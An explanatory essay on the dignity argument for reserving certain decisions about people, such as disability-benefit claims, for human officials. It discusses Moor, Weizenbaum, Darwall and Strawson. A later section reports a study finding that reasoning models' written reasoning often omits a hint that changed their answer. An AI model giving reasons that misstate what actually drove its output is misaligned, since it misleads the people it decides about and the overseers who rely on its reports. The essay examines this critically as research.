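# Decisions reserved for humans: the dignity argument against autonomous AI agents

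## What does it mean to say that a decision must be made by a human?

Some philosophers, lawmakers and religious bodies hold that a human must make certain decisions about people, even if a machine would decide as accurately or better. These are called reserved, or non-delegable, decisions. Common candidates are prison sentences, the refusal of medical treatment and the choice of whom to kill in war. The idea has official backing, at least in a mild form. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed human review of important decisions by algorithms. The most distinctive of several defences of reserved decisions is the dignity argument, according to which leaving certain decisions about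 a person to a machine wrongs that person, even when the decision is correct.

### The matched case

Suppose a woman with a worsening spinal condition applies to a public agency for a disability benefit. She fills in a form and encloses letters from two doctors, but the agency refuses her application. Later she learns that no official opened her file. Software read the documents, compared them with the legal criteria and sent the refusal.

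She might complain that the software misread a doctor's letter, that it refuses people of her background more often than others with the same impairment, or that the refusal letter gives no reasons she can follow or dispute. If the refusal was a mistake, the agency and the software's vendor may blame each other. Lawmakers who want a human decision-maker have similar worries. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, lists arbitrariness, discrimination and lack of accountability among their reasons, along with the charge that a decision without empathy, which replaces a human being with a "data shadow", is incompatible with dignity.

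Error, bias, opacity and the lack of anyone to hold liable are all faults that someone could in principle fix, though it may be hard. The philosopher Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict reoffending. It wrongly marked black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and its owner rejects many of the criticisms, partly because the two sides measure fairness differently. This is a complaint about COMPAS, and a better tool would resolve it. On opacity, *Position: AI's growing due process problem* (2025) argues that people have a legal right to understand and contest certain major decisions, and that AI "in its current form" cannot guarantee it. That objection would not apply to a system that gave usable reasons. A legislature can also make the agency liable for every refusal its software issues.

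Suppose all of this has happened. The agency has compared the software with its most experienced assessors, and they would reach the same decision on every file, including hers (the matched case). The letter explains the refusal in plain words, she can appeal, and a statute makes the agency liable for mistakes. Does she still have anything to complain about?

Susienka argues that the threat to dignity would remain even if human experts agreed that the machine had decided correctly. She thinks someone who loses coverage for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake in that particular life and who also delivers the decision. She separates this from the worry that nobody will answer for errors, since her cases need not involve any error. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* similarly objects that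 decisions by computers are "of a fundamentally different nature", and holds that this problem would persist even if they were no worse than ours. A sceptic will answer that the woman has lost nothing. The matched case cannot settle that dispute, but it does show that any objection that disappears when the machine matches the officials was an objection to a particular machine or to the law around it.

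Agreement with officials is a weaker condition than correctness. If the assessors habitually underrate chronic pain, software that matches them will too. The matched case therefore holds error and bias equal between human and machine without assuming that either is absent. This is an advantage because a perfectly objective machine may not be possible. Susienka points out that someone has to choose what the system should count as success. A bank, for example, may want a credit model that avoids bad loans even if it turns away people who would have repaid. The matched case also makes human decisions easier to defend, since with equal results, requiring a human only takes more time and money. Where the machine decides better, insisting on a human means that some claimants get the wrong result, and critics say that this puts form above outcomes.

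People on different sides of this line can arrive at the same rule. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid. Its rule lets the system build a queue for human review, but the system "may not reject anyone on its own". The stated reason is largely that a mistake can deprive a person of aid, which would no longer apply in the matched case. The paper also calls for the final decision to stay with a human who can be asked "why?", even though the model's weights are directly readable and an explanation is therefore already available. Only this second reason seems likely to still apply if the model improves.

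### Deciding, delegating and acting as an agent

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor considered the objection that machines do not decide anything, and that the agency decided when it installed the software. He distinguished two senses of "decide". In the narrow sense, to decide is just to arrive at a course of action, as when someone picks a card. In the broad sense, it includes looking into the options and weighing them. His example of a machine that decides in the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked some moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and adjusted the formula's weights as it played. He did not think that deciding requires consciousness, since drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. This report uses "decision" in Moor's sense, which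 leaves open the disputed question of whether a machine's decision can do everything that a judge's does.

A decision about a person determines what an identified individual will receive, undergo or be free to do. Susienka focuses on decisions where the decision-maker already owes the person something because of a role, as a doctor does a patient or a judge a defendant. The benefits official owes the claimant something in the same way. This leaves out many automated choices that affect people only incidentally, such as the timing of traffic lights.

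Delegation transfers power, which Moor distinguished from ability. Many people may be able to make an American president's decisions, but only the president has the authority to make them. Likewise, software can be very good at assessing claims while an official still decides each one. The agency delegates when it lets the software's output take effect without a human judgement in between, and Moor wrote that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". The result is a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, regulates such decisions.

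That definition depends heavily on what counts as "meaningful". An official who approves four hundred refusals a day without opening a file is present but hardly involved, and the ICML paper warns that hybrids of human and machine will make the boundary harder to find. People can also blame a computer for a decision that humans made. Moor imagined a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when humans chose the layoff and the computer only identified the fifth of the staff with the least seniority.

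An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting without approval for each step. In the benefits office, an agent might request the medical records, book an examination, choose which specialist's opinion to seek, weigh the reports and stop the payments. The office would then be delegating a series of choices, several of which shape the result before anyone would say a decision had been made. Susienka accepts that such systems are agents in a rudimentary sense, because they have goals and respond to their surroundings. But she denies that greater autonomy is a reason to expect self-reflection or the capacity to recognise another person, so she thinks the dignity argument applies to them unchanged.

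The claimant could have her own agent, which might gather her records, draft the appeal and pick the date of the hearing. This agent decides on her behalf, and she has chosen to use it and can stop. Using it may be unwise, and may weaken her judgement over time, but no other party has imposed a machine's verdict on her. Buijsman and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction in *Autonomy by Design*, where they study the autonomy of the professionals whom software assists and set aside the people whom automated decisions affect. In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, Bhorat covers both groups and more, defending a qualified freedom that includes the protection of jobs, knowledge of where digital content comes from and the ability to make one's own choices. The dignity argument, as it applies to the woman's refusal, is much narrower. It depends on who is subject to the decision, not on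 who owns the machine. For example, a landlord's personal agent that turns down a tenant works for the landlord but decides about someone else.

### Three forms of the right

The ICML paper distinguishes three things a right to a human decision could mean: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to choose a human decision-maker instead of a machine, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision.

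Anyone who worries about misread letters has reason enough to want a person who can overturn the result, so the case for human review doesn't depend on the dignity argument. Human review also fits that argument rather badly, because the machine has already decided before the reviewer sees the case, and a claimant who never appeals never reaches a human. In the matched case, review would change no outcome, so a claimant who still wanted it would have to want it for some reason other than correcting mistakes.

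The most natural reason to let people opt out is respect for their choice. The woman may distrust the software, or she may want to explain her condition to someone in person. The state can honour that wish without holding that a decision by the machine would have wronged her. The United States took this approach in its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which, as Shany notes, includes the option to leave an automated process for a human alternative.

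Permanently excluding AI from a decision is hard to justify without the dignity argument. Fear of error or opacity can justify a ban for now, and the 2025 position paper argues for keeping AI out of decisions that require due process for this kind of reason. But a ban meant to last however much the technology improves needs a reason that doesn't depend on how accurate AI is. Dignity is one such reason, and some religious teaching offers another.

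Even so, dignity alone may not justify excluding machines. Susienka argues for a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, probably those touching liberty, health and close relationships, and leaves the exact list to public deliberation. Yet she would not stop people who want AI judges from having them, and she mentions people who have repeatedly faced bias in their country's courts. Her position is closer to requiring a human by default, while letting people waive that right, than to exclusion. A defender of exclusion must also argue either that nobody can waive the right or that letting a machine decide harms people other than the person who holds it. Susienka offers some support for the second argument, since she thinks that officials who hand over such decisions also diminish their own dignity.

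In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026) reviews the motives for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all counts. He would replace a general right to a "human in the loop", a person involved in making each decision, with human involvement before, after and above the decision process. If he is right, the law has chosen a poor instrument, but the claimant may still have a dignity interest to protect.

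### Weizenbaum and Moor

The dispute has existed in roughly its present form for almost fifty years. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written the early conversational program ELIZA, and *The Limits of Computation* describes how it informed his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the book, Weizenbaum argued that some tasks, such as judging and psychiatry, ought not to be given to computers. In a passage that Moor quotes, he allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in some cases, but objected that they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

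John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, reviewed the book harshly and saw nothing wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient and the surgeon. He repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could attain. He objected that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them, and that a patient in a machine's care would come to regard himself as a mere object. The first claim is recognisably the dignity argument, while the second is a prediction about what patients would believe, which evidence could count against.

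Three years later, Moor replied that competence is an empirical matter. A physician from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone within it, so being an outsider to human affairs does not by itself disqualify a computer. He also found "bases" ambiguous. The word could mean a computer's internal workings, which need not resemble ours if it performs reliably, or the justifications it can offer, which might turn out to be excellent. Justifications matter most under what he called fuzzy standards, where answers can't be clearly counted as right or wrong, as is surely true of disability assessment. Moor pointed to MYCIN, a program that used over 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could explain its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts had found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

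He then tested three general prohibitions and rejected each:

- Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. But if a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives, that would outweigh the pleasure and freedom of deciding for ourselves.
- Computers should never make decisions that humans make more competently. But some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a loss of competence.
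- Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. But if computers drove far more safely, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, there would be a good case for removing the override.

Moor reserved for humans the choice of basic goals and values, and of the priorities among them. We judge every other decision by these standards, including the decision to use a computer, and we have nothing further to check them against. He also left humans with a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a machine is and why it should be used at all, because "one cannot sue a computer".

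Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that this line cannot be held because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make. The benefits software supports her objection, since any threshold for "unable to work" trades wrongful refusals against wrongful awards, and whoever or whatever sets it is ranking values. In the matched case the software at least takes its ranking from the officials, so Moor could accept the refusal and ask only whether the machine is cheaper or quicker. But his test always applies "within the context of our basic goals and values". If those values include having a human being decide one's case, and not merely as a means to accurate results, then Moor's own method would reserve the woman's claim for an official.

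## How could an accurate machine decision violate a person's dignity?

If the software and the officials would both refuse the woman's disability claim, any wrong to her must lie in how the agency decided. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four accounts of that wrong: the agency treated her as an object, judged her by facts about other people, ranked her below a machine, or failed to have anyone take her seriously as a person. All four appeal to dignity, a word with several meanings.

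### Dignity as worth and as rank

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* sorts the uses of the word into four groups: gravity of manner, living up to one's standards, high social position, and an unearned worth or status that all humans share equally. The arguments about machines rely on the last of these, which is a fairly recent meaning. Until about 1830 to 1850, the English word mostly meant rank, and the United States Constitution does not mention human dignity.

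Philosophers disagree about what gives people this worth. Many point to the capacity to choose and to govern oneself by reason, while others point to empathy, creation in the image of God, or simply being human. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron explains dignity without appealing to inner worth. He argues that dignity is still a high rank, but that the law has gradually extended it to everyone by turning the privileges of nobles into universal rights.

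On any of these views, a correct refusal does not damage the source of the woman's dignity. She can reason and choose as well after the letter arrives as she could before. If the refusal still wrongs her, the wrong must be a failure to respect her worth or status, which can happen without damaging anything in her.

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argues that dignity is "a useless concept" that means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy (quoted in Ryan 2026, *Dignity as recognition respect*). Some defenders have replied by distinguishing the word's different senses, though *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate, finds that some of Macklin's critics attacked claims she had not made. Her challenge is fair here, because an argument that nobody can state without the word "dignity" has not yet identified a wrong. The agency has not overridden any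 choice the woman made, so if dignity is only autonomy, she has no complaint. If dignity is respect for persons, someone has to explain what respect requires beyond the right answer.

### Treating a person as an object

Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price. Something with a price can be exchanged for an equivalent. Thomas Hobbes had thought that people have a price too, which is whatever others would give for the use of their power. Kant answered that a person is "exalted above all price" and concluded that we must never treat people merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) explains that we may still rely on other people's work and talents, as long as we don't treat them as if their usefulness were all that mattered.

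In 1956 the German constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig turned this idea into a legal test, the object formula. The state violates human dignity when it degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Applied to machines, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to treat a person as a mere object.
2. An agency that lets a machine settle a person's claim treats that person as a mere object.
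3. So the agency wrongs the person, even if the machine decides correctly.

The best-known application of the formula is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The court held that this would violate the dignity of the passengers and crew, because the state would be killing them as a means of saving others. The court said this was true even if they had only minutes to live, since dignity does not depend on how long a life will last. It also rejected the idea that people who board a plane consent to this risk.

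It reached the opposite conclusion about a plane with only attackers on board. They had chosen what they were doing and could stop at any time, so holding them to the consequences respected them as people who direct their own lives. (The court still struck down the whole provision, because the federal parliament had no power to enact it.)

The ruling gives little support to the second premise. A human minister would have given the order, and even the most conscientious minister would have violated the passengers' dignity, so having a human decide is not enough to prevent objectification. The court based its reasoning on what the state would do to the passengers and why, and on their inability to do anything about it. The agency, by contrast, is not sacrificing the woman for anyone else. It refuses her claim based on evidence she supplied about her own condition, and she can add to that evidence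 on appeal.

A defender could cite the court's broader wording, which also forbids treatment that calls into question someone's "quality as a conscious subject", and argue that software does not know there is a subject behind the file. But then "object" just means a person whom nobody has recognised as a person, and the lack of recognition is what needs explaining. Macklin's charge applies especially here, because the formula can be applied so broadly. In a 1970 wiretapping case, the same court admitted that people are quite often mere objects of the law, since they must comply whatever their interests. The constitutional lawyer Horst Dreier, in *Große Würde, kleine Münze* (FAZ, 2001), wrote that appeals to dignity had become commonplace in Germany, and argued that even Dürig's formula did not confine them to extreme cases.

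### Judging a person by other people

Dürig's phrase "replaceable quantity" suggests a more specific complaint. A statistical system learns from thousands of past cases and places the new one among those it resembles. Susienka objects that she would be judged by her postcode or her parents' actions, when she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". As an argument:

1. When a decision affects someone's fundamental interests, that person has a right to a judgement of their own case.
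2. A machine's output only reports what tends to be true of similar people.
3. So a machine's decision denies the person that right, even when it is correct.

When students could not sit their exams during the Covid-19 pandemic, algorithms in Britain and elsewhere set their grades from past performance and averages. Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, objects that this reduced individual students "to mere statistics". Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms conflict with the law's commitment to individualised justice because their authority comes from facts about populations, whereas courts have traditionally based theirs on careful evaluation of the person before them.

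Human officials also rely on generalisations. An assessor who has read five thousand files judges the next one partly by comparing it with the others. A doctor can read the woman's spinal scan only because earlier patients with similar scans had similar symptoms. Liu and Liang (2020) quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who holds that what looks like individualised analysis "is simply an aggregate of stereotypes". A patient who learns that 95 per cent of people survive an operation has learned something about her own prospects, so Susienka's claim that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability is too strong.

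A defender can reply that the scan is more closely tied to the woman as an individual, because it shows her own spine, while her postcode shows only where she lives. This is a good reason to exclude postcodes, but it applies equally to an official who distrusts certain neighbourhoods, and software can decide from the scan and the doctors' letters alone. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, writing about law enforcement, argues that the right to be "treated as an individual" does not rule out statistical prediction. She says it requires that people can anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid them, and that it forbids treating unchosen traits as evidence of law-breaking. A machine could meet these conditions where a human official might not.

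*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that no rule, however good, works for everyone, and asks what happens to the people it does not fit. This is a serious practical worry about software trained on few patients with a rare condition, but it does not favour human judgement in the matched case, because the officials there miss the same exceptions as the software.

The Prindle Institute (2026) raises a different problem by asking how an algorithm can treat people as free if it works by predicting what they will do. For example, a court might deny bail because COMPAS, a risk-assessment program, puts the chance that a defendant will flee at 75 per cent. But a judge who denies bail because the defendant seems likely to flee is also making a prediction. The objection is to detaining people for what they might choose to do, whether a person or a program estimates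 the risk, and it doesn't apply to deciding whether a woman's spine prevents her from working.

The individual-judgement argument therefore supports rules about evidence that would apply to both officials and software, so it gives the woman no reason to insist on an official.

### Ranking a person below a machine

Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, suggests that the problem may be one of hierarchy. Power over someone's fate implies a higher position, so automated decisions might suggest, "at least in the eyes of some", that machines stand above people. Being able to opt out, or to challenge the result before a human, would reaffirm the person's standing. The idea fits Waldron's theory well, because if dignity is a high rank that everyone holds, placing someone beneath a tool looks like a demotion. Put more formally:

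1. Whoever or whatever decides a person's fate ranks above that person.
2. No person should rank below a machine.
3. So no machine should decide a person's fate, however accurately.

The first premise is doubtful. A traffic light controls when drivers stop, and nobody thinks it is their superior. Being someone's superior in the sense that matters to equality seems to require a social position, which the benefits software doesn't have. It cannot look down on the woman or expect her deference. The agency still has power over her, as it did when officials read the files. Automation might even reduce the hierarchy, because a claimant no longer has to please an official with discretion over her income. Some philosophers who object to social hierarchy have defended automated government for roughly this reason.

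The argument is stronger when it compares how different people are treated. Suppose the agency sent poor claimants to the software but gave wealthy taxpayers in dispute with the state an hour with an official. This would imply that the claimants were not worth anyone's time. Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that in organisations, placing an AI decision-maker over someone might act as a new signal of that person's status. But this complaint is about unequal treatment, so it would disappear if everyone got the software.

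The case would also be different if the machine had aims of its own and nobody could overrule it. The word "subordination" would then fit much better, because people would be living under a power that was not simply a tool of some human institution. But officials chose the criteria the agency's software uses, and they can switch it off.

### Recognition respect

In "Two Kinds of Respect" (1977), the philosopher Stephen Darwall tried to explain how everyone can deserve equal respect when some people deserve more than others. He argued that the word "respect" covers two attitudes. Appraisal respect is a high opinion of someone's character, which people earn to different degrees. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. For persons, the relevant fact is that they are persons. A benefits official who thinks a claimant is a liar still owes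 her recognition respect.

Ryan uses Darwall's distinction to explain three British court cases about Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, infants with devastating brain damage. The courts allowed doctors to withdraw treatment so that the children could die with dignity. Yet the infants had no capacity for reason that treatment could threaten, and continuing treatment did not obviously violate any right based on their being human or being loved. Ryan proposes that treating them with dignity meant properly weighing the morally important facts about them and acting accordingly. If so, dignity depends on how a decision is made as well as on its outcome, and a correct decision could still fail to treat someone with dignity if the decision-maker did not weigh those facts properly.

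Susienka goes further and requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision, by endorsing it as their own and taking responsibility for it. Passing on a machine's conclusion is not enough. Her argument is roughly this:

1. When a decision touches someone's fundamental interests, that person has a right to recognition respect from whoever has the duty to decide.
2. Recognition respect requires a moral agent to appreciate what is at stake for that person and take responsibility for the decision.
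3. Software cannot do this, and if it decides alone, no human does it either.
4. So a solely automated decision denies the person recognition respect, even when it is correct.

The woman in the benefits office example would complain that the agency left her without an income and nobody there ever considered whether to do so. Her complaint isn't about accuracy, and it doesn't depend on the word "dignity", so it meets Macklin's challenge.

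A critic might answer that the agency has already shown respect through its rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry on respect, laws and institutions can express respect, as a ban on torture does. A legislature that funds disability benefits and sets fair criteria has taken disabled people seriously. Susienka would reply that this is respect for claimants in general, and that the woman also deserves respect from a person handling her case. She makes the same point about a court system in which AI judges everyone. Such a system would treat all defendants equally, but no judge would recognise any of them as an equal.

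Indifferent officials are a harder problem for the dignity argument. Suppose the human assessor would have refused forty people in a morning without thinking about any of them. If the woman loses nothing when software decides her claim instead, having a human decide cannot be what matters. Susienka accepts part of this. She thinks making a life-changing decision about someone should not leave us cold, "and so much the worse for us if it does", so the indifferent assessor wrongs the woman too.

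The inattentive assessor still differs from the software because he could have paid attention and had a duty to, so the woman can blame him and his manager can discipline him. An agency that automates the decision ensures that nobody will have the occasion to pay attention. But this argument implies that the woman deserves an attentive official, and a law that merely requires a human decision gives her only a chance of getting one. That chance is small if most assessors are indifferent, and if some are contemptuous, she may reasonably prefer software, which at least cannot despise her.

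Lotteries seem to refute the second premise. Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients whose claims are equal in every respect. Many philosophers think the doctors should toss a coin. A coin can't appreciate anything or take responsibility, yet tossing it may be the most respectful option available, because it gives each patient the same chance and doesn't pretend that one matters more. In 1969 the United States also used a lottery, drawing birth dates from a glass jar to decide the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Some of them surely thought the war was wrong, but the main objection was hardly that a mindless process set the order.

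People do a good deal of judging before a fair lottery begins. The doctors examined both patients, found no reason to prefer either, and only then decided to toss a coin. They can take responsibility for all of that. If the agency drew lots to decide which disabled people would receive benefits, regardless of how ill they were, claimants would be right to feel insulted, because their reasons would have counted for nothing. The software, unlike the coin, takes over the weighing of a person's reasons, which the doctors did themselves.

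This defence narrows the recognition argument, because it allows that a process without a mind can decide what happens to someone without disrespecting them, provided that people have already considered the claims it settles. A critic could reply that the agency's officials did consider such claims when they approved the software's criteria. But they considered only types of claim, and none of them has considered this particular one. The two sides ultimately disagree about whether that is a real loss, and the matched case can't resolve the disagreement.

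Even so, the recognition argument is the strongest of the four. It explains how a correct decision could wrong someone. The object formula can explain this only by borrowing the idea of recognition. The recognition argument also doesn't depend on a doubtful contrast between human and statistical reasoning, or on the idea that software has a social rank. And it applies only where fundamental interests are at stake, so the agency could automate its appointment letters without wronging anyone.

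The weakest point in Susienka's argument is the claim that software cannot recognise anyone. She reasons that AI lacks self-consciousness, emotion, a body like ours, and the shared vulnerability that makes compassion possible. These are substantial claims about minds, and future systems might put some of them in doubt. She adds that even a machine able to bear the moral weight would lack the obligations people have to one another. That seems less secure, since obligations can come with a role, as a newly hired doctor's duties to patients do. Her claim would hold only if a machine could not occupy such a role, which depends largely on whether it can answer to the people it decides about.

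### What the officials lose

Susienka gives a separate argument for her claim that officials diminish their own dignity by handing decisions over. She draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people develop fully only by helping to form the values they live by, and that democracy decays when they lose the sense of "effective responsibility". She argues that officials and citizens who leave hard decisions to machines let their moral capacities weaken.

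Susienka's best example concerns the law. People who apply a rule to one case after another keep having to ask whether it is a good rule. She mentions those who defied the Fugitive Slave Act, an American law for returning people who had escaped slavery, and jurors who acquit because they reject the law. In the benefits office, an assessor who keeps refusing people whose pain comes and goes may start to think that the criteria are unfair. Software can produce the same refusals and even report the pattern, but the agency will have fewer people who have faced those claimants and felt uneasy about turning them away.

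This worry is plausible, but much of it is a prediction about how automation will affect people over the years. Susienka thinks the harm is less acute in a single case than as a general practice. Officials relieved of routine files might use the time to visit claimants and understand their lives better. An agency could also keep its staff practised in judgement by having them decide a sample of claims and leaving the rest to the software.

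The argument also gives the woman herself no special claim. She has an interest in living under institutions whose staff still think about what they are doing, but everyone else in the country shares it. If the agency insisted on a human decision mainly for the good of its officials, she might wait months longer so that they could exercise their consciences on her file, which comes close to using her as a means. Officials' loss of responsibility is a reason for a government to limit automation, but only the recognition argument explains why she in particular could say that the agency had wronged her.

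## Can a machine answer to the person it decides about?

The woman whose claim the agency refused may want not only to appeal, but also to tell whoever refused her that the refusal was unfair and hear their reply. Philosophers call this moral address, which means making a moral demand on someone who can recognise it and reply. People are answerable when the person affected can demand reasons from them and they can respond to the demand as their own responsibility. Some defenders of reserved decisions think nobody should have to accept a life-changing decision from something that isn't answerable. Their argument doesn't depend on the machine deciding badly, so it applies to the matched case too.

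### Moral address

The idea draws a good deal on *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture about free will in which Strawson (1962) pointed out how much we care about the attitudes that other people's actions express. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They rest on a demand that other people show us some degree of goodwill or regard.

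An excuse such as "he didn't realise" removes our resentment of a particular act, but we still demand goodwill from the person who did it. With a very young child, or someone in the grip of a delusion, we largely suspend that demand. Strawson called this the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a case to manage, treat or train. He wrote that you can fight or even negotiate with a person you see this way, but "you cannot reason with him" and can at most pretend to.

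The woman can take only the objective attitude towards the benefits software. She can learn how it works and send it better evidence, but resenting it would make no more sense than resenting a locked door. Officials can take the same attitude towards her. Strawson noticed that we sometimes view ordinary adults this way, as an aid to policy or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement", and an official with a heavy caseload probably does. But the official can drop the attitude when the woman comes in and argues.

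Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) analyses the demand itself. Suppose Jones is standing on Smith's gouty toe. Smith could point out that moving the foot would reduce the pain in the world, which would give anyone nearby a reason to help move it. Or he could demand that Jones get off. The demand gives Jones what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, which exists because Smith has the authority to make the demand and Jones is accountable to him for complying. Similarly, a private who ignores a sergeant's order to do push-ups wrongs the sergeant, even if the push-ups are pointless. Darwall calls such reasons "authority- rather than outcome-regarding", which is why they could still matter when the outcomes are identical.

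Korsgaard explains in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* that, for Darwall, such a demand succeeds only if the person making it has the authority to bind the other party. That person also expects the other party to treat the demand as a reason for acting. The woman surely has the authority to demand fair treatment from the agency. Her complaint might change the software's output, as a new scan would, but the software would then be using it as evidence about her case, when she meant it as a demand.

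### Three things a refused claimant may want

When the woman asks why the agency refused her, she may be asking for a causal explanation. Perhaps the software would have approved her claim if her specialist's letter had not said that she can walk 200 metres.

She may instead want a justification, which would show that the refusal was right. For example, the criteria might exclude anyone who can walk more than 50 metres, and the legislature might have had good reasons for that limit. A justification can be sound even if it had no influence on the decision, as when an official refuses a claim on a hunch and later discovers that the rules support him. A true explanation of what caused a decision may also fail to justify it.

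Or she may want someone who takes responsibility for the decision and could change their mind. The software can reverse its result if she sends more evidence. An official could also conclude that the 50-metre limit is unfair to people whose pain varies from day to day, use whatever discretion the rules allow, and press for a different rule.

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, describe a clinician who misses a diagnosis, leaving her patient permanently disabled. Even in hindsight, she can't explain or justify the mistake, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for it. Vallor and Vierkant, following the philosopher Antony Duff, count an apology, a remedy or a change of practice as an answer, and sometimes a better one than a reason. People may even have to answer for damage they didn't cause. If a passing car hits a car you borrowed from a friend, you owe your friend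 an account of what happened and some help with the police report.

A right to explanations would not guarantee answerability, although explaining can be part of it. De Groot (2019) observes in *AI-infused decisions* that medicine's move from "doctor knows best" to informed consent pushed doctors to tell patients about the limits of medical knowledge, and that this challenged the doctors' power over them.

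### A conversation with the software

Suppose the agency's software is a language model, a system trained to produce text, and claimants can question it. The woman asks why it refused her. It replies that, according to her specialist, she can walk 200 metres with a stick, which is over the 50-metre limit. She objects that the specialist saw her on a good day. The model says it is sorry and understands how frustrating this must be. It adds that eligibility depends on what she can do on most days, so a diary of her symptoms would help. She says this rule punishes people for having good days. The model gives two arguments for the rule and one against, acknowledges that reasonable people disagree, and confirms the refusal.

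Many officials would give a worse explanation. The woman now knows what to send with her appeal, and she can check the justification against the published rules. But she can't easily tell whether it describes what caused the refusal. The model wrote it after the refusal, when she asked, and nothing guarantees that it is accurate. If a separate program scored her claim and the language model only talks to claimants, the model is explaining a decision it didn't make.

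Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems more promising. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether such reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent.

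Suppose the woman's file contains a note from an earlier assessor who thought she was exaggerating. If the note tipped the model towards refusal, but the model's stated reasons are all about walking distance, she will waste her appeal arguing about walking distance. The study shows that sensible-looking reasons, even ones written before the answer, can leave out something that changed it. Its percentages can't be assumed to hold for the software an agency would buy today, because the models it tested date from early 2025 and a benefits claim is not a multiple-choice question.

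Vallor and Vierkant cite evidence from cognitive science that people, too, often don't know their true reasons for acting, and that the reasons they give when asked may be invented. An official who had read the note might sincerely say that he refused the claim because of the walking distance, even if the note had influenced him. Software has an advantage, because the agency can delete the note, run the claim again and see whether the result changes. It can't do that with an official, who will remember the note. With enough testing, a machine might offer a better causal explanation than a person could.

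An official's apology is harder for a model to match, because the claimant can take it as a sign that the official regrets something and may act differently next time. The model's apology is text that suits the conversation, and the model might have produced an equally graceful one for an outrageous refusal.

### Vulnerability on both sides

Vallor and Vierkant think that answering to someone requires being vulnerable to them. Drawing on Strawson and later philosophers, they treat responsibility as a skill that people have to keep practising. Other people's resentment, and the shame it causes, help to maintain that skill. A clinician who has seen her patient's distress may check her next uncertain diagnosis with a colleague. Her reputation and livelihood are also at stake, so she and the patient can each hurt the other, whereas software can't feel shame or lose a livelihood.

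Vallor and Vierkant argue that the people around the software are often also out of reach of the person it decides about. In one of their examples, a patient uploads test results and an autonomous system returns the wrong diagnosis. A medical professional, working in a team with engineers and data scientists, had been checking samples of the system's output. None of them has ever met the patient, and it isn't clear that any of them owes her an answer. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap, because nobody whom the patient trusted with her care is there to face her response.

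Having a person deliver a machine's decision doesn't necessarily give the people affected someone who can answer for it. They describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. The agent has to take the passenger's anger but didn't cause the cancellation, knows no more about it than the passenger does and can't help. Once an AI system chooses the replacement flight, they write, the agent is "no more than an organic display screen". They think this also wrongs the agent, who has no chance to act responsibly in a situation that calls for it.

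A mistake harmed the misdiagnosed patient, but the refusal in the matched case may be correct, and then nobody owes the woman an apology. Much of Vallor and Vierkant's argument is also about how blame makes people behave better in future. Engineers can improve software without making it feel ashamed. If better behaviour were all that mattered, people would have little reason to complain about software that already performed as well as the officials.

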